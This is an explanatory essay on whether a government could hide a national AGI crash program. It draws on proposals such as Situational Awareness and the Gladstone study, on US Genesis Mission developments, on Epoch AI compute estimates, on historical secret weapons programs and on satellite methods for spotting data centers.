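# Could a Country Keep a National AGI Crash Program Secret?

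## What a secret national AGI project would involve

A secret national AGI project is a hypothetical state program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) while hiding the effort from rival governments, the press or the state's own legislature. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the crash program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A crash program is a state effort that spends far beyond normal budgets to reach a technical goal as fast as possible. An AGI crash program could be covert, with the state concealing its existence or purpose, or declared, with the state announcing both but possibly keeping the methods classified.

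Building AGI with present methods would take a great deal of compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. Training a leading model occupies a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months, in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to hide an AGI project would therefore have to hide chips, buildings and power lines as well as people and documents. Because chips differ in capacity, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

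### The proposals

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a government AGI project for years before Situational Awareness, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, brought the idea to a wide audience. His case for state control starts with the risk of theft. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, known as weights, and a rival who copies the file gets the product of the whole investment. The techniques behind the model, which he calls algorithmic secrets, can leak in a single conversation. Aschenbrenner doubted that private companies could protect either from a state that made the theft its top priority. He cited a security expert's view that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of losing the weights to a single-digit percentage. He wanted data centers disconnected from outside networks and guarded like military bases,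 with researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring. He expected a core team of a few hundred to move to a secure site between 2026 and 2028.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security side of trade with China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. MeriTalk reported that this topped the commission's list of 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. A program could reach AGI in the looser sense of "most cognitive work" well before it met that standard. The commission can only advise Congress, which would have to provide the money.

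The most detailed early study was *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which the consultancy Gladstone AI released in April of that year. It drew on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, data center builders and others. Harris and Harris concluded that a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, would need a new data center with security built in from the start. They also concluded that the government should tie the project to operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. They thought the United States might have to break ground on a gigawatt-scale site within months, and that security at AI companies' existing labs was far too weak for such a project.

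These people all made their case in public, and the secrecy they proposed was mostly limited. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect weights and techniques. If Congress funded a program on the commission's advice, it would know the program existed. Harris and Harris themselves asked for enough oversight to keep the project democratically accountable. A government that wanted to hide the whole project would have to go much further.

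A state may also not want a Manhattan Project at all. Governments buy steel, jet engines and computers from a largely open industry and keep secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons. If AGI is a general input of this kind, a defense ministry could buy it from private companies and classify only its uses. The state would then have no crash program to hide. The case for a state project is stronger if the model itself is the weapon, since a rival who obtains it needs little else.

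### What the United States has declared

The closest thing to a declared American AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its aim is narrower than that comparison suggests. It directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform, train models on federal scientific data, and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The order does not mention AGI. It requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities and the research it has produced.

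Genesis has since grown in public view. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first-year cohort. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that companies have added $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing time and model access. Genesis director Darío Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the work. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

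On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in the name of an American body therefore means that the body deals with AI, and is not evidence that it is building a superintelligence.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day. In this voluntary agreement, each company promises four layers of checks on its models: technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Officials met the signatories again on December 3. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration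 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The government has added two bodies since the accord. The Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in mid-October 2026 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force will commission a study of AI risk and set up a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. On November 5, the Justice Department launched a task force against foreign and criminal interference in American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists Genesis, faster permits for data centers, technology exports and school programs. None of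 these has the announced aim of building AGI for the state.

As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence of a covert American project. Official sites and news coverage describe only declared bodies like those above. An intelligence chief heads an AI task force, but its published duties are to coordinate and to assess risk. How strongly the lack of evidence counts against a hidden program depends on how likely one would be to be detected, which has to be judged from the evidence on satellites, chips and leaks.

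One cannot apply the American result to other countries. Harris and Harris point to China's announced infrastructure investment of about $250 billion, adjusted for purchasing power, and say that it "could be viewed as" the opening of a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy. This is only a suspicion, because ordinary industrial policy would produce the same announcement.

### How large a crash program could get

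The best-known public estimate of scale comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI and published on July 2, 2025. Berg and Ho imagined a project, started by the US government, that pools private computing resources and takes a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025 terms. Agencies and companies have so far committed a total to Genesis equal to about 6% of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share.

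They then estimated in two ways how much computing such money would buy. First, they took the Apollo-level budget for three years, set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, and assumed that chips give 30% more computing per dollar each year. Running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Second, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gave about 27 million H100e and roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over the same 100 days. Their headline figure, which lies between the two, is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025 and about 10,000 times the run that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

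Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average draw of 5.7 GW. This is better read as a low estimate, because it assumes that chips become 40% more energy-efficient every year and that the 40% utilization rate also applies to power use. Without those assumptions, the same computing capacity would need about 38 GW at the server wattage Berg and Ho use.

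Even so, the cluster in the estimate would be nearly eight times as big as any AI data center now running. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Some planned sites are closer in size. Berg and Ho gave the planned capacity as 3.4 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 gigawatts at Homer City, Pennsylvania, but noted that both plans kept changing.

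The estimate describes what the United States could buy, but nobody knows how much compute AGI requires. If better algorithms reduce the requirement, a much smaller project might be enough. Berg and Ho also assumed ample political support and no war over Taiwan, and they acknowledged that a jump of this size needs trial runs, which take time regardless of funding. They modeled power for a single site, but a government could spread the work across several so that no one site used so much electricity.

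The scenario also leaves the degree of secrecy open. In it, the government would use emergency production law to get gas turbines ahead of other buyers or requisition the output of nearby power plants, so that it had power in time. To get the chips, it would take over machines that private companies had bought or were about to buy. Suppliers, utilities and shareholders would notice most of this. A covert project would have to disguise these measures or accept being slower or smaller without them.

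### What is hidden, from whom, and how well others know it

"Secret" can refer to quite different things about the same project:

- Existence: whether the program is under way at all. A state may also admit to a data center and lie about what it is for, which makes the project covert just the same.
- Location: which sites hold the chips and the researchers.
- Size: how many chips, how much power, how many people and how much money.
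- Progress: what the program's best models can do, and how far it still is from AGI.
- Methods: the algorithms, the training data and the weights.

A rival may know that a project exists, where it is and roughly how big it is without knowing whether it is six months or six years from its goal. A hacker could also copy the methods and never learn where the next data center will be built. Methods are probably the easiest of the five to keep within a small group. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner guessed that only dozens of people at a given lab need to know the details of a breakthrough, whereas construction on the scale above takes a large workforce and many suppliers.

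The groups a project might be hidden from have different ways of finding out about it. Rival intelligence services have satellites, intercepted communications and agents. Journalists and the public can look at permits, company filings and commercial satellite images, and can hear from people willing to talk. Legislators can examine budgets and hold hearings, and in some countries a few of them receive classified briefings that their colleagues do not. Hiding a project from one group does not hide it from the others, and a foreign rival may learn of advances before the home government does. Harris and Harris thought the Chinese Communist Party might at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did.

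Discovery also comes in degrees. An outsider may suspect a project because some purchase or building has no good explanation. An intelligence service may reach a confident private assessment from sources it cannot reveal. Or someone may have proof that they can make public and others can check. Different responses need different amounts of evidence. A private assessment could be enough for a state to act under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. A government that wants allies to join in sanctions will usually need evidence it can show them.

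### Why the country matters

The United States has the best access to chips because Nvidia is an American company, although Harris and Harris point out that fabrication and packaging happen largely in Taiwan and that Chinese factories make key data center components. But an American project would be harder to keep secret than a Chinese one, because Congress controls the money, the press is free, and the companies that own most of the compute answer to investors. In China, the party controls the press and the legislature, and Aschenbrenner expected China to find a 100 GW cluster much easier to build than the United States would. China's main constraint is chips. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays CNBC's account of the US-China commission's latest annual report, reports that Chinese chipmakers are still behind Nvidia and that Chinese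 companies rent Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. A Chinese project would have to make its chips at home, smuggle them, or rent them from foreign owners, who are unlikely to keep the project secret.

A smaller state would have to import nearly all of its chips from a few sellers, and it might not have enough electricity. A load of 7.4 GW is about 15% of the generating capacity that Berg and Ho assume for Pennsylvania, and many countries have less capacity than Pennsylvania. Such a state could not hide a project of that size on its own grid. It could more plausibly get a hidden AGI by stealing the weights from someone else, a risk that worried Aschenbrenner, who named North Korea among the possible thieves. It would then need only the chips to run the model, not a training cluster.

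## What earlier secret weapons programs show

States have hidden large weapons programs before, and historians and inspectors have since worked out how rivals learned of some of them. The Manhattan Project is the closest match in scale to an AGI crash program. The Soviet biological weapons program and Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow better illustrate a different problem, in which outsiders can see the buildings but cannot tell what they are for. All of these programs had signatures, which are observable traces such as construction, purchases or a change in what scientists publish.

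### The size of the Manhattan Project

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) counted the workforce using a once-secret personnel report. The project was mostly discussion and paperwork in 1942, but by June 1944 it employed 125,310 people. Many soon left. In an average month, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, quit or lost their jobs. Wellerstein therefore estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

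Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran plants. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most. Officials told workers only what their own jobs required, a practice known as compartmentalization. So hundreds of thousands of people knew that a secret project existed and where it was, but few could have told a foreign agent what it was for.

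The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. That was enormous for a research project, but small enough to go unnoticed amid spending on ships, aircraft and ammunition.

### How officials handled Congress and the press

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that the bomb would cost $400 million. He warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" and recommended a fund that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) reports that Bush also feared any committee would dismiss the bomb as science fiction. The bomb cost five times his estimate, so officials had to keep asking for more money.

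At first the War Department paid for the Manhattan Project with funds that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production", a budget heading vague enough to cover almost anything. By 1944 the project needed more money, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Vannevar Bush approached the leaders of both chambers, and Congress authorized another $800 million under the same heading. Only seven or eight members knew what it would buy, as the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator was invited to the secret meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

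Other members of Congress noticed the project anyway. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The project employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, and members were hearing about it from constituents. The committee on war spending that Harry Truman chaired as a senator had wanted to visit the Hanford site, but the War Department had refused. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, now said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that this was the department's most secret and most important project, and that he did not know its nature himself.

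Patterson proposed giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while. He also suggested a tour for four members of Congress who had proven discreet. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge.

Edmondson searched the floor debates on the 1944 bill and found no real discussion of what was in it, but Patterson's memo describes a great deal of private talk among members. The public record made the secret look safer than it was. By early 1945 some members of Congress knew that the project existed, where its main sites were, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, though the department still kept its purpose from them.

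The press worked under a voluntary code, which the Office of Censorship enforced with rebukes, not fines. On June 28, 1943, the office's director asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, atomic fission "or any of their equivalents", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The request kept the subject out of print, but every editor who read it learned that the subject was sensitive.

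In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013) judges that the worst breach came in March 1944. John Raper, a Cleveland Press columnist back from a vacation in New Mexico, published a story about a "forbidden city" called Los Alamos. He put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its head, and repeated local talk of huge explosions and a rumor about a beam that stopped aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Groves also made sure no other paper picked up the story.

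Smaller leaks were routine. The project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people who should not have had it, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). That is about one case for every 320 people who worked on the project, and it includes only the cases that security agents found. Most seem to have been careless talk. Agents even investigated Protestant ministers in the South who had mentioned uranium-235 in sermons, but they traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

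### Flyorov and the missing papers

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched physics journals for work on nuclear fission and found that scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on it for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin in 1942 that the Germans and the British and Americans must be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet program.

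The silence in the journals was weaker evidence of a secret program than Flyorov assumed, though people often retell the story as proof that secrecy gives itself away. The strength of such evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the silence is if a secret program exists than if none does. The ratio was lower here because physicists had begun withholding papers by their own choice. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts how one group tried to restrict publication on chain reactions as early as the spring of 1939. A broader agreement among American scientists followed in 1940, so the journals went quiet about two years before the United States had a crash program. Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British but only half right about Germany, which had a uranium research program but never built anything like Oak Ridge.

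Flyorov's letter may not have mattered much either. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, months before Flyorov wrote. It is also unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, according to the New York Review of Books, which draws on the historian David Holloway. The letter was probably most useful as confirmation, since Flyorov had used public material to reach the same conclusion that the agents had reached from stolen documents.

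### Spies in the project, and enemies who knew nothing

The Soviet Union's best sources worked inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born theoretical physicist and communist, had fled to Britain from the Nazis and was already passing secrets to Moscow when he joined the work in America. Ted Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He offered to spy because he thought the Soviet Union should not fall behind on such a weapon, and, like Fuchs, he did not start for money.

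Both gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which uses conventional explosives to crush a plutonium core until it detonates. Two independent sources were worth much more than one, because Soviet officials feared that American counterintelligence might be feeding them a false design. Other agents supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge and small samples of uranium. The spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material. Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Soviet intelligence had a clear general picture of the project by the start of 1945. Truman got his first full briefing at the end of that April, the month he became president.

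American security officers did not know how badly they had failed to stop espionage in the Manhattan Project. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's official history, in a passage from 1944, credits them with preventing the loss of any substantial amount of information. British and American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy only in 1949, from intercepted Soviet cables. Security failed partly because several agencies shared counterintelligence and because the project needed talented physicists too badly to be selective. Its leaders also cared more about keeping Congress out than about catching spies.

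Germany and Japan learned almost nothing. German intelligence assigned an agent in Lisbon to find out about the project, but he was a double agent. Wellerstein finds no sign that either country acted on the Cleveland story. Their own scientists also doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war. Japanese physicists advising the navy concluded during the war that even the United States could probably not build one in time to use it. When news of Hiroshima reached the German physicists held by the British at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. These men knew that a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort, and they could not imagine that anyone had made that effort.

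The Manhattan Project's guards and censors kept it secret from Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union knew a fair amount about it. The Soviets had sympathizers among the scientists and took the possibility of a bomb seriously enough to keep looking for information.

Stalin had been receiving reports on the atomic bomb for years when Truman mentioned to him, at the Potsdam conference on July 24, 1945, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan, and asked nothing further. Truman and Churchill both thought he had not understood what Truman meant, and the Americans had no idea how much he knew.

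Spies gave Stalin early warning of the American bomb program, but he did not match the American effort during the war, when the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and had little to spare. He started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, and its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading for more support in September 1944, according to the Wilson Center. Stalin made the bomb a top industrial priority only after Hiroshima, when he set up a special committee under his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, as Physics Today recounts. The spies' reports saved the Soviets time on the design, and their first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, exploded in August 1949.

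### The Smyth Report

On August 11, 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government published a technical history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, gives several reasons for publishing it. Some officials thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about so important a weapon, and they expected the Soviets to find out most of the report's contents anyway. Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also worried that reporters and tens of thousands of former employees were about to start talking. An official account would make clear what they could and could not discuss.

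The report deliberately left out some information, but Soviet engineers still learned from it which methods of separating isotopes were worth trying and what problems to expect. It also served as a textbook for the thousands of people whom Beria's committee was drafting into the work. Soviet spies could then fill many of the gaps. Groves believed that the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical ones. His critics replied that the broad outline would save a rival more time, and the historian Michael Gordin judges them more right than wrong.

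For AGI, the equivalent of the broad outline would be news that a certain approach had worked at a certain scale. A government could keep its methods completely secret and still reveal the most useful fact by announcing success.

### Biopreparat, a weapons program in ordinary buildings

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons, and soon afterward it expanded its secret biological weapons program. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organization that the government founded in 1973–74 and presented as a civilian producer of vaccines and other biological products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people and the whole program, including military laboratories, about 60,000. The state hid the program's purpose from foreign governments and its own citizens, and many of the program's employees knew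 only their own part of the work.

The program nearly came to light in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The laboratory belonged to the army, not Biopreparat, but was part of the same effort. Later that year, émigré newspapers reported an epidemic. In March 1980 the US government asked Moscow to explain, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

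This was a good cover story, because anthrax does occur in livestock in that region and people do catch it from infected meat. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so outsiders had little to check it against. American intelligence never accepted the explanation, but many independent scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988 and were fairly well received. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

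Meselson reached Sverdlovsk with a team after the Soviet Union collapsed. They used the victims' home addresses and work shifts to map where they had been on the day of the release. The locations fell in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The team published the result in 1994, fifteen years after the accident. The addresses and work shifts were the strongest evidence, and they had been there since the accident, but the city was closed to foreigners.

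The United States also had satellite photographs of several suspected plants, but could tell little from them about what the plants were for. Factories that grow anthrax for weapons and factories that make vaccines both need fermenters, dryers, animal houses and sealed laboratories, so they look much alike from above. The differences were inside the plants, in what the fermenters held, how much spare capacity there was, and whether there were chambers for testing airborne germs.

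Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. He described a Soviet biological weapons program much larger than Western analysts had supposed. His account let them make sense of sites they already knew about.

The program continued after it was exposed. Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account secret and pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they had other business with him, including arms control. Soviet officials denied everything but let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after removing or disguising much of the evidence. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic and ordered an end to the program.

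### Fordow, and the Iraqi program that inspectors missed

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. That many centrifuges are far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. Iran was hiding the plant from governments that might bomb it and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

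The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant on September 25, 2009, at a summit in Pittsburgh. American officials told reporters that day that Western intelligence services had watched the site for several years and had waited until they could prove what it was for. The services have never said exactly when they learned of it. Commercial satellite images, which the IAEA later examined, showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. But a mountain tunnel can also hold ammunition, so the digging alone did not prove the site was for enrichment. The public learned of Fordow about three years after work resumed.

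Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on September 21, four days before the announcement. American officials believed that Iran had learned its secret was no longer safe and wanted to declare the plant before someone else did. Iran said the rules required it to report a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so its letter was early. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted a newer rule, which required notice as soon as it decided to build, and could not drop that rule on its own. The American account fits the timing better, because Fordow was still far from finished and Iran's own reading of the rules gave it no reason to write that week.

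The letter made the covert plant a declared one. Inspectors arrived in October, Iran continued building, and enrichment began there around the end of 2011. The episode brought Iran censure at the IAEA and more sanctions, but Iran kept the plant. The United States bombed it in June 2025, almost sixteen years after the announcement.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) borrows three terms for how states pursue nuclear weapons. A state that hides keeps its whole weapons effort secret until it can present a finished arsenal. A state that sprints races for the bomb openly. A state that hedges builds up its ability to make weapons under cover of a legal civilian program and puts off the decision to make them. States can switch between these strategies, as Iran did when it moved Fordow from hiding to something closer to hedging.

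Iraq's enrichment program is the clearest case of a secret nuclear program escaping detection. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began to enrich uranium in secret. It mainly used large electromagnets, a method Oak Ridge had used in the 1940s and most foreign experts considered obsolete. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly, but they checked only the sites and materials that Iraq had declared, and Allison and Herzog note that the inspection system largely missed the program. It came to light only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers. A defector helped them know where to look. Iraq first tried to move and destroy the equipment, then admitted to the program that July. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the work could have gone on for years.

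### How far the record applies to AGI

The answer to "how long did it stay hidden?" depends heavily on who was looking.

| Program | Large-scale work began | A foreign rival understood it | The public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Soviet Union: in outline from 1941. Germany and Japan: August 1945 | August 1945 |
| Biopreparat | 1973–74 | 1989 | 1992 |
| Fordow | about 2006 | some time before September 2009 | September 2009 |
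| Iraqi enrichment | 1980s | 1991 | 1991 |

These are four famous cases, and their average would mean very little. They show that a large program can stay out of the newspapers for three years or more. That may be long enough, because a crash program is meant to be short. Berg and Ho's scenario ran for about two and a half years.

The record also omits programs that nobody has exposed, which makes secrecy look more fragile than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that every covert program has a 5% chance of being exposed each year. After twenty years, a little over 60% would have been exposed, and those would have stayed secret for eight or nine years on average. The average for all the programs would be twenty years, because the ones still secret are the ones that last longest. The distortion is probably small for programs the size of the Manhattan Project, because among half a million people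 someone eventually talks, and archives eventually open. It is larger for small programs and for recent ones, such as China's secret effort to build advanced chipmaking machines, which the press reported only in 2025.

Some gaps in the record, by contrast, make secrecy look easier than it was. Governments may have dropped programs early because they expected to be caught, and histories of secrecy rarely include those programs. Intelligence services also keep quiet about what they find. They had discovered Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment site, years before newspapers reported it.

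The Second World War made secrecy easier in the United States than it would be now. The official history of the Manhattan Project attributed its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. Editors followed a censor's requests, and Speaker Sam Rayburn later claimed to have silenced a reporter who had learned of the $800 million by appealing to him as a good American. A peacetime American AGI project could not count on any of this. Its budget would also be harder to hide, since Berg and Ho's $122 billion a year would take up more than a tenth of today's American defense budget.

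Congress may be a weaker check than this suggests. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that a modern lawmaker would quickly tell the press about such a secret. She was less sure, because only a few senior members would hear of it, and members of the intelligence and armed services committees tend to keep secrets. The end of wartime censorship changes little for China, where the party controls the press.

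The war also made the Manhattan Project easier to hide, because the country was full of new factories and secret bases, and one more fenced site in the desert did not stand out. The AI boom now provides similar cover, because companies are building very large data centers in many places for commercial reasons, and a state project could look like one more of them. Flyorov's method would also work less well today. Leading AI companies already withhold the details of their best models from competitors, so the disappearance of papers on some technique would be weak evidence of a state program.

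Rivals are much more alert today, which makes a secret program easier to detect but will also produce false alarms. Germany and Japan failed to detect the American bomb program partly because their experts thought a bomb couldn't be built in the time available. The American and Chinese governments have both heard public calls for an AGI race, and each has a large intelligence service with reason to look for the other's project.

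Allison and Herzog point out that enriching uranium takes large plants or leaves detectable emissions, whereas a small laboratory can do the final assembly of a weapon. Inspectors therefore watch the uranium. An AGI project has a similar division, since it needs large data centers but a small laboratory can develop the algorithms. But enriched uranium has few uses and inspectors can weigh it, while a data center can run a shopping site one month and train a model the next. In this respect an AGI project is closer to Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, than to Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Its facilities, like Biopreparat's, could be in plain view for years before a defector such as Vladimir Pasechnik revealed what they were for.

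No treaty forbids a state from building AGI, and no agency has the right to inspect its data centers. The lack of inspectors makes an AGI project easier to hide. A state would also have less reason to hide one than Iran and the Soviet Union had for their programs, because they were concealing violations of agreements they had signed.

Allison and Herzog argue that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis. For example, the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program led to an agreement that gives the IAEA broader inspection rights in states that accept it. They compare hiding with detection using a score, RAI = P − D, where P is a state's ability to hide a nuclear program and D is everyone else's ability to find it. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives a score of −30, an advantage for detection. These are assumed values on a scale they devised, not measurements, but they reflect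 a common view among experts that hiding a nuclear program is currently hard. AGI has had no crisis like the one over Iraq, so the tools for finding a hidden project are untested.

Commercial satellites are the biggest change since these programs began. In 1944 no outsider could photograph Oak Ridge from above, and for most of Biopreparat's existence only governments had such pictures. Today newspapers and research groups can buy them, which makes it much harder for a country to hide the location and size of a large site, even from its own public. Pictures are less useful for working out what a site is for. American analysts had pictures of Soviet germ factories, and Western intelligence services watched the tunnels at Fordow, but in both cases they needed more information to determine the sites' purpose.

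## What satellites and power use reveal

A large AI data center is easier to recognize from above than a Soviet germ factory was. Nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where analysts can count it. From that count they can estimate how much power the site can use and roughly how many chips it holds. But most public tracking starts with a site already named in company statements, permits or news reports, and a government with a covert project would try to keep its site out of all three.

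### How analysts find a site and watch it grow

Epoch AI runs a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. They also occasionally find sites by chance. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Analysts sometimes know only which county a data center is in. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings on it. They then compared the buildings with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. A rival looking for a covert project might have to search a whole country this way.

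Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to show cleared land and new buildings, though each pixel covers ten meters. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually diesel, in rows along its sides
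- a substation that brings in power from the grid.

Some data centers have less equipment visible from outside. Chinese builders often put the substation in its own building, so only the cables show. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's researchers expect that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

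Satellite images are most useful for following construction. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with what its builder, Khazna, had announced. An image from May 2024 shows two construction yards and white storage units. Khazna didn't announce the project until October, and an analyst with only the May image could not have known that the yards belonged to a data center.

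Outsiders could check Khazna's claims once it had named the site. The company said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

A rival has plenty of time to take satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the sites it followed took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Pictures taken before the roof goes on are especially valuable, because the foundations can show how many rows of racks the builder plans to install.

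### From fans to megawatts

To turn a picture into a power estimate, Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure the fans. They have collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which show how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. They then use two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

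Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

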